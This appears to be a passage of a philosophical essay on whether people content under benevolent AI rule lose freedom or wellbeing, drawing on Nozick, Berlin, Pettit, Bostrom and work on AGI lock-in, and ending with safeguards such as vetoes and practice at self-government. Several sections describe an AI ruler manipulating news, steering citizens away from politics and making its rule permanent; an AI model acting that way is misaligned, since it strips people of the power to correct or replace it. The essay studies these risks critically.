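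Nozick then imagined other machines that would meet some of these objections. A transformation machine would make the user brave and kind, but he thought nobody would use it and then climb into the experience machine's tank. A result machine would bring about in the real world whatever the user would have achieved. Nozick was still uneasy, because these machines would live people's lives for them.

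His argument counts against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad. If hedonism is true, anyone who would feel better in the tank would have a better life there. If people understand the offer and still think real life is better, the most likely explanation is that something besides experience matters. But their judgment doesn't prove this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that everyone should.

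In 1989 Nozick added an example that doesn't involve a machine. A man is proud of his art and happy with his family, and he never finds out that critics laugh at his work, his wife has affairs and his children detest him. Nozick thought few parents would want such a life for their child, however good it felt.

### What people choose

For decades philosophers mostly assumed that nearly everyone would refuse the machine. Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in North Carolina, suspected that people were refusing because they disliked change. As The Chronicle of Higher Education reported, he told undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a computer program, and asked whether they wanted to unplug. He gave three groups different information about the real life that awaited them:

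| Real life outside the machine | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| No description | 54% |
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

Half the students turned down Monaco, although it offered a real life and wealth. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. But the groups had only about 24 students each, so the 13% were three people. The philosopher Basil Smith also objected that leaving the machine would mean losing one's friends and home, and that it isn't irrational to want to keep them.

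In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to design a fairer test. When he gave Nozick's original case to 79 first-year students, 66 refused to plug in. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction.

In Weijers's revised case, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. He must choose one or the other for good. About 55% of students said the machine would be best for him, compared with the 16% who had accepted Nozick's offer for themselves. Weijers also tested versions in between. Removing distracting details raised support for the machine by about 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger added 12, and giving the stranger a past in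 both worlds added another 12.

In a survey Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven published in 2018, 29% of participants said they would accept an experience machine, while 53% would accept a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia argues that the pill tests something different, because someone who takes it still sees the world as it is but gives up having feelings that fit her circumstances. That makes the pill a better comparison for Huxley's *soma* than the machine is.

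People's attachment to each other may explain much of their attachment to reality. Weijers (2019) reports in *There's No Place Like Home* that 42% of 140 Americans thought it would be best for them to enter a machine permanently. He told another 101 that all their friends and relatives had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% of them chose to plug in.

### What survives if intuitions are biased

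These results show that Nozick's original case is a poor test, but not that hedonism is true. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that Boris's machine was far more enjoyable than his real life, so someone could value reality for its own sake and still think the extra pleasure outweighed it. *Experience machines, conflicting intuitions and the bipartite characterization of well-being* (2018) likewise interprets people's answers as calculations about trade-offs, which don't directly reveal what those people think has value.

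Rowland therefore made Boris's two possible lives equally happy. Of 81 people, 73 said he should choose reality. The survey didn't offer "it makes no difference" as an answer, which is a serious mistake according to the article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But Rowland had also asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

A more damaging objection is that Boris's real life was just as pleasant as the alternative, so anyone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that reality matters should choose it. Rowland's result is therefore good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that people's judgments in comparisons like this also reflect moral approval, because a person in the real world can help others.

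De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, again defends the bias explanation and adds that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But *AI Wellbeing* (2025) still presents the machine as an argument against hedonism, because many people judge life inside it to be considerably worse.

The surveys can't resolve the underlying disagreement about well-being. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, bases hedonism on the principle that nothing can benefit or harm someone unless it affects how her life feels. Nozick thought that a connection to reality is valuable whether or not anyone feels it, or even wants it. Showing that people are biased against the experience machine weakens one argument for Nozick's view, but Bramble's principle still needs its own defence, and the deceived artist remains a hard case for it.

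### How the comfortable country differs

The experience machine is a poor model of managed contentment, whatever it shows about hedonism. Citizens of the comfortable country have really climbed the mountains they remember climbing, and their friends exist and like them. A historian there can make a real discovery, and her neighbour can be brave or mean. But they lack the power to decide together how their country works.

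Nozick's result machine comes closest to the situation of these citizens. The AI system supplies the hospitals and budgets they would have wanted, without their having to do anything. Some people would be disturbed, as Nozick was, that a machine is living part of their lives for them. But most voters today spend little time on politics, and few feel that the engineers who run the water supply are living their lives for them.

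The comparison with the tank is stronger if the ruler deceives people. If the system manipulates the news and convinces a citizen that self-government is hopeless, she is mistaken about her country, much as Nozick's artist is mistaken about his family. A hedonist would see no harm in the mistake itself, but anyone who values knowledge would, even if the citizen's friendships were real.

The experiments also suggest that a vote would not settle whether this is a good way to live. People today might reject the comfortable country partly because it is unfamiliar, and people raised there might reject self-government for the same reason.

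### Freedom and lost desires

The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative liberty, the absence of obstacles that other people put in someone's way, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains the difference with doors. Negative liberty depends on how many are open, while positive liberty is more about going through the right ones for the right reasons.

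In a 1958 lecture, Berlin first defined negative liberty as not being prevented by others from doing what one wants. He later realised that this had the absurd consequence that a ruler could free people by removing the desires he had decided not to satisfy, and a prisoner could free himself by ceasing to want to leave his cell. The Mises Institute notes that Berlin dropped the original wording from the 1969 edition, which defined liberty as the area in which a person can act unobstructed by others.

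On Berlin's revised account, a locked door makes someone less free even if she has no wish to go through it. Shaping people's preferences can therefore make them content with the locked door, but it doesn't make them freer. EBSCO's *Four Essays on Liberty by Isaiah Berlin* describes his warning that governments could dispose of the problem of liberty by eliminating people's desire for it, so that nobody would think of the awkward questions.

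A supporter of AI rule might answer that citizens of the comfortable country agree on what they want, so no political questions remain. Berlin (1969) partly agrees. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he writes that where people agree about ends, only technical questions about means remain, which experts or machines could settle. But he thought that liberty, equality and other real values conflict, and that free people will always disagree about how to balance them. If he is right, complete agreement would be a reason to ask how it had come about.

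Even so, Berlin's revised account gives no obvious reason to condemn the comfortable country, because its citizens are allowed to found an opposition party. Anyone who objects to their situation has to explain what is wrong with having that option when somebody else could take it away.

### The kindly master

*The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* (Pettit, 2009) offers such an explanation. Philip Pettit is a leading defender of republicanism, the philosophical view that freedom requires the absence of domination. A person is dominated if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if that power is never used.

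Pettit compares this view with those of Berlin and the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. A critic had asked Hobbes about a man who decides not to play tennis, unaware that someone has locked the court. Hobbes answered that the locked door is no obstacle to the man until he wants to play. Applied to a citizen and an opposition party, the three views give these results:

| Situation | Hobbes | Berlin | Pettit |
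|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler bans the party, and she wants to found it | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| The ruler bans the party, but she has lost interest | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| The ruler allows the party, but could ban it at will | Free | Free | Unfree |
| The ruler allows the party, and citizens could stop a ban | Free | Free | Free |

Pettit also states the difference in terms of probability. Hobbes multiplies the chance that a person will choose each option by the chance that someone would interfere if she did. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she tries to found the party, and the ruler would certainly stop her. Her chance of interference is 30%, but it falls to zero if she loses interest, so Hobbes would have to say that losing interest has freed her. Berlin ignores what she is likely to choose and requires the chance of interference to be low for every option. Pettit requires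 that chance to stay low even if the ruler turns hostile.

Pettit's argument for the extra condition extends Berlin's. Berlin argued that if people could become free by giving up their desires, a prisoner could free himself without leaving his cell. Pettit adds that if a ruler's goodwill were enough to make people free, they could free themselves by flattering him. He finds both conclusions absurd. His example is Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose indulgent husband, Torvald, lets her do much of what she likes, but only while he is willing.

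The clearest case is the slave of a kindly master. *Digital Domination* (2025) points out that a slave will probably adjust his behaviour to suit a master who might intervene, so the master can control him without intervening. A contented slave is still subject to this power, and may just no longer notice that he is adjusting.

Real slaves had good reason to hide discontent. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, wrote in 1845 that slaves asked about their masters almost always said they were content, partly because slaveholders sent spies among them. He also thought that owners had to damage a slave's mind to produce sincere contentment, writing that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one". Real slavery combined domination with violence, fear and enforced ignorance. To judge what is wrong with domination alone, a philosopher has to imagine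 a case without those other harms, and horror at real slavery may influence people's judgments about the imagined case.

Some philosophers think domination alone does not make people less free. Matthew Kramer imagined a gentle giant who could easily subdue everyone nearby but has no wish to, and lives quietly by himself. Kramer argued that if there is almost no chance of the giant interfering, his neighbours are as free as they would be without him. Someone who shared this view would want to know how likely an AI ruler was to turn hostile. Pettit would reply that the neighbours still depend on the giant's character, which they cannot control.

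Republican philosophers have begun to apply this argument to AI. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) concludes that by Pettit's standard, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. Pettit requires citizens to have "equally shared control" over those in power, which would be hard to achieve with a governor far more capable than its citizens.

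By Pettit's standard, whether people in the comfortable country are free depends on whether they have an effective check on the system. They have one if parliament could still remove the system and the system would obey, even if they don't use it. Their legal right to remove it would no longer protect them once they couldn't manage without the system or it could ignore the vote. They could therefore be free at first and dominated fifty years later, under the same laws and with the same level of contentment.

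### Whether secure welfare matters more

A defender of AI rule can accept all this and still deny that it matters much. Even in a perfect democracy, a citizen with one vote in ten million has almost no control over her government. Many people would think it reasonable to give up that vote if it meant their children would never be poor or die of a preventable disease, and it would be odd to tell a parent in a badly run democracy that she was better off keeping her vote.

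The philosopher Richard Arneson has a principled version of this argument. He thinks nobody has a basic right to the small amount of power over other people that a vote gives, and that societies should distribute this power in whatever way leads to the best results. Democracy has usually been a good choice by that test. Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, since governments that must face voters have a strong reason to prevent one. But if an AI system would prevent famines anyway, this reason for keeping democracy disappears.

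Robert Dahl wrote a well-known criticism of the old idea of rule by the wise. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* summarises his objection that guardians would need a practically impossible degree of both knowledge and virtue. A very capable AI system might have the knowledge, but citizens would still need a way to tell whether it had the virtue. If they could not follow its decisions, it would be harder to judge than any human guardian.

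The defender also promised *secure* welfare, which a ruler's kindness alone cannot provide. Suppose the system's goals have a 1% chance each year of changing for the worse, perhaps after a faulty update. The chance of this happening at least once in a century is about 63%. If people could replace the system, they might suffer for a few years rather than indefinitely. Someone who cares only about welfare therefore has a reason to want control as insurance. This reason weakens as people become better able to ensure the system's good behaviour by other means.

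### One citizen and four theories

One case shows where the theories disagree. Marta lives in the comfortable country and is healthy and cheerful. She plays the cello in an amateur orchestra, has close friends and knows a great deal about birds. At twenty she wanted to sit on her town council. Nobody has lied to her, but by thirty she had lost interest because the AI system decided everything important. Now, at fifty, she never thinks about it.

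| Theory | Has Marta lost anything? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No | Power would not make her life feel better |
| Desire satisfaction, counting all present desires | No | She has what she wants |
| Desire satisfaction, excluding badly shaped desires | Perhaps | It depends on how she lost interest |
| Objective list without self-government | No | She has friendship, knowledge, play and beauty |
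| Objective list with self-government | Yes | She lacks one of the goods on the list |
| Non-domination | Yes, if the system has no effective check | It could change her life at will |

A hedonist would say that Marta's life is good because it feels good, and that losing her ambition may have spared her some disappointment. The hedonist could still object if the arrangement made future misery more likely, or if Marta would have enjoyed the council more than the cello.

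Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Philosophers often prefer them to hedonism because they seem to explain what is wrong with the experience machine, since most people want to live in the real world. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions whether desire theories avoid hedonism's problem, because some people do want to plug in, and a simple desire theory implies that they would be better off doing so. Similarly, if a ruler made everyone want to be powerless, the theory would imply that powerlessness was good for them.

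A desire theorist can avoid this by refusing to count desires that a ruler has shaped, but then has to say which ones those are. Every desire has causes, and Marta probably loves the cello because her parents played it to her. If she gave up politics because the orchestra took all her evenings, her change of mind looks like anyone's. If an assistant had steered her away from the council, as Ines's did, most people would be more suspicious. In the case as described, she adapted to the council having nothing to do, much as Elster's fox adapted to grapes he could not reach. Two women could have the same life and feelings at fifty, and under this version of the theory only one of them would have lost something.

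Going back to her original desires wouldn't solve the problem either, as Parfit's would-be poet shows. *AI Wellbeing* discusses narrowing the theory in a different way, by counting only things a person finds truly appealing, not those she is merely disposed to pursue. That would exclude a man's compulsion to watch videos he no longer enjoys, but it would still count Marta's love of the cello and wouldn't help decide whether her indifference to politics should count.

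An objective-list theorist holds that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, so the verdict on Marta's life depends on what is on the list. The legal philosopher John Finnis included knowledge, play, friendship, beauty, religion and practical reasonableness, which means directing one's own life sensibly. Marta could have all of these. Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes being able to take part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life, which Marta can't do. She has lost one good on that list and kept many others, which is a reason to think her life lacks something important but hardly a reason to call it wretched.

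Non-domination is a different kind of standard, because it mainly concerns people's relationship to power. Pettit could agree that Marta's life is going very well and still say that her society wrongs her. Someone who cares only about welfare may find this hard to accept, since it means that an arrangement can be unjust without making anyone's life worse. People accept something similar when they object to a secret search of a house, even if the searchers take nothing and the owner never finds out.

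### When nobody's effort is needed

The theories treat power as one good among many, but an AI system that could govern for people could also do most other things for them. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers how people might live in such a world. He assumes that technology is fully mature and society has solved its main practical and political problems.

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy. People could still fill their time with hobbies, children and exercise. In deep redundancy, effort loses its practical point in those activities too. A person has little reason to go to the gym if a pill makes her just as fit, or to spend an afternoon choosing curtains if a machine can predict better than she can which ones she will like. A robot might even comfort a baby more effectively than a devoted parent could.

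Bostrom suggests several things that might still make such a life worth living. Pleasure is the most obvious, and he thinks dismissing it as trivial would be a mistake. People could also have richer experiences, such as a deep understanding of beautiful or important things. They could do things for their own sake, and adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they try to get a ball into a hole without carrying it there. And some purposes might arise from relationships and traditions that call for a person's own effort, as when a son wants to honour his dead father and can't have a robot do it for him.

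Self-government could be another purpose of this last kind. A people might want to decide for themselves even if a machine would decide better, just as the son wants to visit the grave himself. But a council that the system could overrule would give its members only an artificial purpose, like golf. For the purpose to be real, their decisions would have to take effect, including some of the bad ones. Hospitals or roads would then be somewhat worse, and people who had never known bad hospitals might not know how much they were giving up.

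### When such a world would be an existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Managed contentment would meet this definition only if it were permanent and destroyed most of the value the future could have had. A single comfortable country would not meet it, and neither would a comfortable world that people could later change.

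Permanent rule by machines might not meet the second condition. In its profile of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours allows that some disempowered futures could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society that benevolent AI systems manage and control. Humanity might even choose to leave the future to AI systems that it considered worthy descendants. But the organisation worries that people might hand over control by accident, in a way that few of them would endorse, to machines with no conscious experience or to digital agents locked in fierce competition.

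People in such a world may be unable to tell which of these has happened. In two imagined futures, ten billion people on Earth live like Marta for a million years. In the first, the system in charge also fills thousands of other planets with flourishing conscious beings, while in the second it fills them with unconscious machines that make more machines. Life on Earth could be the same in both, but someone who thinks the value of the future depends on how many good lives it contains would call only the second a catastrophe. Someone who thinks humanity's potential includes directing its own future might call both catastrophes.

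People also disagree about what a good future would be, which gives them a reason to want the power to correct mistakes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a permanent AI ruler has good goals and produces a future worth 100, and a 20% chance that its goals are subtly wrong and the future is worth only 10. The expected value is 82. If people kept enough control to notice and fix half the bad outcomes, the expected value would rise to 91.

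But people with control could also ruin a good arrangement. With these invented numbers, the benefit of keeping control disappears if people would turn a good future into a bad one more than one time in eight. Someone who trusts the AI's goals and distrusts voters could therefore prefer permanent AI rule without being a hedonist or indifferent to freedom. To justify that choice, they would need good evidence about the AI's goals before people gave up the power to change them.

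## Whether contentment can make rule permanent, and what recovery would require

Permanent rule would have to be far more reliable than any government has been. A ruler with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing power each year has an even chance of lasting about 700 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, he would have to cut that yearly risk to about 1 in 1.4 million. Contented people may be less likely to rebel, but contentment can also fail, and whether it lasts depends on how many of those failures a very capable machine could prevent.

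### How each kind of rule ends

Coercive rulers depend on the people who carry out their orders, and those people often remove them. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by irregular means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 and popular uprisings only 32. Even an uprising may depend on the army. When Romania's soldiers changed sides in December 1989, the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the same day. Force is also expensive, and it creates grievances that people can easily trace to the regime, such as the imprisonment of a brother.

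A ruler who relies on contentment needs soldiers less but must keep supplying whatever makes people content. Several oil states became unstable when the price of crude collapsed in the 1980s. People also come to expect more, compare themselves with others, and have children who never agreed to the bargain. Comparison with outsiders is the least predictable of these dangers, since West German television seems to have made East Germans more content.

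A ruler can use contentment and policing to back each other up, for example by keeping police in reserve for a bad year. But human police, unlike police robots, need the same food as everyone else, so a shortage that brings out crowds may also make the police unreliable.

| Kind of rule | How it fails | What a capable AI ruler could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Enforcers change sides | Use machines as police and soldiers | Someone else could gain control of the machines |
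| Coercive | Surveillance and prisons cost too much | Automate them | Little, in a rich economy |
| Coercive | People resent those who hurt them | Find organisers early | Resentment could outlast many years of control |
| Contentment | Supplies stop | Keep reserves and spare systems | A rare failure could affect everything at once |
| Contentment | Expectations outrun improvement | Improve life slowly and steadily | Growth might have to slow eventually |
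| Contentment | People see a better life elsewhere | Govern the whole world or control the news | Old books and films also invite comparison |
| Contentment | Children want something different | Control their upbringing | Nobody has tested a lifetime of AI persuasion |

### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when some feature of civilisation, such as who rules it, becomes practically impossible to change. The philosopher William MacAskill is mainly concerned with the lock-in of values. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, describes MacAskill's idea as a future point when the values that control actions stop changing.

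For years, few people examined whether this was technically possible. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this century may be the most important in history, admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his case for lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". In 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made a much more detailed case in *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do practically all the intellectual work people can.

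Past regimes changed because rulers died, successors wanted different things, officials reinterpreted the founders' rules, or enemies invaded. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove all these causes. An institution could store its goals in an AI system that understood them and keep many exact copies of that system. It could compare the copies regularly and repair any that differed from the majority. If a question came up that the founders had never considered, the institution could put it to a fresh copy of the original system.

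If each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks, and the faults are independent, the chance that most of five copies go wrong together is about 1 in 100,000. With 15 copies, it is less than one in a trillion.

The institution would need to be dominant to be safe from enemies. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. They conclude that it could then pursue almost any goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

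Their argument shows what might be possible if designers can make AI reliably pursue the goals they intend, but it doesn't predict that anyone will do this. The calculation about copies also fails if the faults are not independent, and a flaw in the original design or a malicious update would affect all 15 copies at once. The AI's goals could also become hard to interpret. A system told in 2040 to keep people content might face a world in 2940 where half the population are digital minds. A fresh copy of the original would have to learn about that world before it could work out what contentment meant there, and learning might change its judgement. Hanson has also argued that large organisations and software systems tend to rot, as people keep adding patches until nobody can safely change anything. An AI system might avoid this by redesigning itself from scratch, but every redesign would be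 another chance for its goals to shift.

If lock-in did work, the ruler would no longer need contented subjects, just as Williamson's humanoids don't need them. Contentment would matter most beforehand, while people could still prevent lock-in. A population might have to stay satisfied for only thirty years, while the system took over the army and the power stations.

That possibility should not be treated as a forecast. Sienicki and Sienicki require a separate argument for each step between handing authority to machines and losing it for good. People already hand many decisions to machines, but this is not evidence that they could never take those decisions back.

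### Losing the motive or losing the capacity

A society can lose the desire to govern itself while it is still able to. In the first years of AI rule, a contented country would still have many former ministers, judges and accountants, but they would not want to return to work.

The Congo had the opposite problem in 1960. Its people wanted independence, and Belgium granted it that June. But the colonial government had educated fewer than 30 Congolese to university level, and the army had no Congolese officers. Soldiers mutinied within a week, and the richest province declared itself independent a few days later. Belgian and other foreign interference made the crisis much worse, so lack of training was only one cause.

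Motive can return quickly. Chen and Yang gave students a lasting interest in foreign news with only a few months of encouragement, and in threshold models a quiet crowd can become a large one in a day. Skills can take longer to rebuild, and training a judge takes years. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which models dependence on AI, finds that recovery takes longer when people keep less of their ability to relearn. In the model, recovery took 28 units of time when people kept 25% of that ability and 77.8 units when they kept only 1%. The units are abstract, so only the ratio between the two numbers is meaningful. The paper recommends using training, written records and apprenticeships to keep the ability to relearn above about 10%.

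Recovery could become too expensive even if it remained physically possible. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would be so expensive that institutions would always have more reason to keep using the machines. It does not determine where the threshold lies for real systems.

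Motive is usually quicker to restore than skills, but something has to trigger it. Wanting power gives people a reason to learn the skills they lack. But people who have the skills and no interest in power may not notice anything is missing until a shortage, a scandal or a foreign broadcaster makes them think about it, and by then they may have lost the skills too.

### How societies lose what they know

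Small losses of knowledge compound when people learn only from the generation before them. If each generation passes on 70% of what it knows about running a town, 49% remains after two generations and about 17% after five. If each passes on 95%, about 77% remains after five.

The size of the group may affect how much survives. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, offered an explanation for why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and barbed spears. Tasmanians had once made bone tools too, but these disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago.

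In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most people do it worse, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and they become the next generation's example. A larger group is more likely to include such people. The average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β is how much people's attempts vary, and ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. If α is eight times β, the skill improves when there are more than about 1,670 learners and declines when there are fewer. For an easier skill, with α seven times β, the turning point is about 620. If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 1,000, the easier skill would keep improving while the harder one slowly died out. Henrich thinks this fits Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools vanished.

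N counts only the people who learn the skill from each other. If only 600 people took part in politics in a country of ten million, N would be 600, as on a very small island.

In Henrich's example of fishing, Tasmanians may have lost the desire to fish as well as the skill. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago. When Europeans later offered fish, Tasmanians refused it with disgust, although they readily accepted other things. But some archaeologists think the bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians' ancestors may never have fished.

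The rest of Henrich's account is also in dispute. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, point out that the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making are bone points, which were easier to make than the baskets and seaworthy bark canoes they still produced. The model also depends on people copying the best performer, but in many small societies people learn mainly from their parents. If everyone learned that way, population size would have no such effect. People can also make up for a shortage of gifted learners by practising more.

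Evidence from other societies is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. But Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that also tested other explanations, such as environmental risk, and only two found a link with population size. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* mentions small populations that kept highly complex technologies. The laboratory experiment in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* found that paper planes flew further over successive generations when each person could study one earlier plane, but not when they could study two or four. People with more examples may have had too much to remember.

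So there is little reason to trust any particular threshold, or to assume that a small group must lose what it knows. A few hundred people who practised self-government seriously might preserve that knowledge for a long time.

### What records can't hold

Written records could stop losses from compounding. If each generation learned 70% of a complete manual, instead of 70% of what its parents remembered, the fifth generation would still know 70%.

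But manuals leave things out. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), argued that even nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge, which people can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of its opposite, explicit knowledge, as information that can be put into words or symbols and so stored and copied. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists were excellent and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, partly because they had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on the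 American bomb.

Mackenzie and Spinardi concluded that if every designer died without training a successor, people would have to reinvent much of the craft. Their examples also offer some hope. Both countries succeeded within a few years because their governments badly wanted the result and knew it was possible. People trying to recover self-government would at least know that others had once managed it.

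Teaching machines could pass on some of what manuals omit. A machine could watch a pupil chair a practice meeting, point out that she had ignored the quieter members, and let her try again fifty times. It could do this just as well if nobody had chaired a real meeting for two centuries. But no archive could supply political knowledge about particular people, such as which neighbour keeps his promises. The system in power might also control the machines.

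### Three recoveries

Hebrew is the best-known case of a language that regained native speakers. People had stopped using it in everyday life by about the year 200, but Jews continued to pray, study and write in it, and by the nineteenth century they were publishing Hebrew novels and newspapers. Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, who moved to Jerusalem in 1881, raised his son to speak only Hebrew. Schoolteachers in the new farming settlements probably did more to spread it. By the end of the First World War, about 40% of Jews in Palestine gave it as their main language. Hebrew still had a large literature and many readers, and immigrants from different countries needed a common language. The revived language differed from ancient Hebrew because speakers had to coin thousands of words, and their other languages influenced their pronunciation and grammar.

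Books were much less useful for recovering Polynesian navigation. By the 1970s no Hawaiian knew how to cross the open ocean by the stars, swells and birds, as their ancestors had. The Polynesian Voyaging Society built a traditional canoe, *Hōkūleʻa*, and turned to Mau Piailug, one of a handful of master navigators still practising, from the Micronesian island of Satawal. In 1976 he guided the canoe about 4,000 kilometres to Tahiti without instruments. A young Hawaiian, Nainoa Thompson, studied with him and in a planetarium, and made the voyage himself in 1980. The knowledge had survived among a neighbouring people who still sailed, and it might have vanished if Piailug had refused to teach outsiders. Thompson learned this related tradition and reconstructed part of what the Hawaiians had lost.

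The Baltic states recovered self-government. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had been independent for about two decades when the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940. In August 1989 perhaps two million people formed a human chain across the three countries, and in 1991 all three won international recognition. Older people still remembered independence. Emigrants had kept up communities and embassies abroad, and the United States had never recognised the annexation. As Soviet republics, the three also had their own ministries and legislatures, which reformers could take over. Latvia brought back its 1922 constitution, and in 1998 Lithuanians elected a president who had spent most of his career as an environmental official in America. The Baltic states had lacked the opportunity to regain independence until Mikhail Gorbachev loosened Soviet control and a coup against him failed.

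Coercive rule left the Baltic peoples' desire for self-government largely intact, and in 1989 they formed a human chain to demand independence. A population that had been content for fifty years would still have its ministries and old constitution, but perhaps nobody who wanted to join such a protest.

All three cases are successes, so they can't show how often recovery fails. Ireland, by comparison, has had its own government for a century and teaches Irish in its schools, but of the roughly 1.9 million people who told the 2022 census they could speak the language, only about 72,000 spoke it every day outside education. Most Irish people already share English, so they have no practical need to switch. Citizens whose government already worked well might likewise see no practical need to run it themselves.

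### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is for people to keep practising self-government. The US Naval Academy dropped lessons in celestial navigation in the late 1990s and brought them back in 2015, partly because a cyberattack could disable satellite navigation. A country could likewise have people run some towns, courts and budgets without AI. These people would have to make real decisions, since they would learn little about using power from serving on a council that had none. Volunteers might be hard to find. Many Swiss villages rely on part-time resident officials and often struggle to fill the posts. Requiring people to make some decisions without an AI adviser might help more of them stay in practice.

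Some communities might choose to live without AI. The Amish, Christian communities in North America that restrict modern technology, have grown from a few thousand people in 1900 to about 400,000. Such communities could preserve skills and show everyone else another way of life to compare with their own. But the Amish rely on the surrounding country for hospitals and defence, and they know how to run farms and churches but not, for example, a health ministry. Amish children also usually leave school at about fourteen, which limits what they can choose later.

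A country could make AI rule expire unless people voted periodically to continue it. Britain has a similar rule for its armed forces, whose legal basis lapses unless Parliament renews it. That renewal has become routine, and the vote on AI rule would probably become routine in the comfortable country too. A trial period without AI might make the vote more meaningful. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes letting people stop an AI system's advice, spend some time without it, and then take back the decision and responsibility for it. A whole country could try this for a month before each vote, starting with services where mistakes would not kill anyone.

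A reserved human veto would let people block certain decisions, such as changes to the constitution or to the AI system's own goals. But a veto can become unusable if nobody uses it. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill passed by Parliament since 1708, and a refusal now would cause a constitutional crisis. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* also warns of "legitimacy laundering". Officials who can point to a formal channel for objections may find it easier to hand over even more decisions, even if no objection ever succeeds. One test of a veto is whether people have used it recently and whether the system then complied.

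Designers could also change what AI systems aim for. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose an AI that tries to increase people's long-term power. Their measure considers how well people could achieve many possible goals, not only their current ones, and gives extra weight to people with the least power. An AI system with this aim would gain nothing by persuading Ines to stop caring about the council, because her ability to influence it would still count. The maximisation is "soft", meaning that the system favours higher-scoring actions but does not always choose the highest-scoring one, because an error in the measure could make an extreme choice dangerous.

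Heitzig and Potham worked through simple model situations, and measuring the power of ten million people who want conflicting things would be much harder. The result would also depend on which possible goals were counted. The comfortable country might score very well if the list contained many private ambitions and few political ones. An AI system that was better than everyone at protecting human power might also conclude that it should stay in charge.

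### Whether a ruler would allow them, and whether anyone should

A ruler who wants to stay in power has little reason to permit any of this. He might tolerate manual skills as insurance against a breakdown, or a veto if he distrusted his own machines, but he could withdraw his permission later. By Pettit's standard, a safeguard that exists only by the ruler's permission is no check on him. People would therefore need to establish safeguards while they still had power, and keep control of something the system could not do without, such as its electricity or the factories that make its chips. Several countries with separate systems would be harder to lock in than one worldwide system, and people in one country could help restore what another had lost, as Piailug did for Hawaii.

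But it may also be wrong to keep people discontented on purpose. If Marta is happy with her cello and her birds, a campaign to make her miss the town council would harm her to guard against a danger that might never come. This is a good argument against creating shortages or frightening people about a ruler who treats them well. It is much weaker against teaching children how to run a meeting or keeping accurate records of how people once governed themselves, since neither requires anyone to be unhappy.

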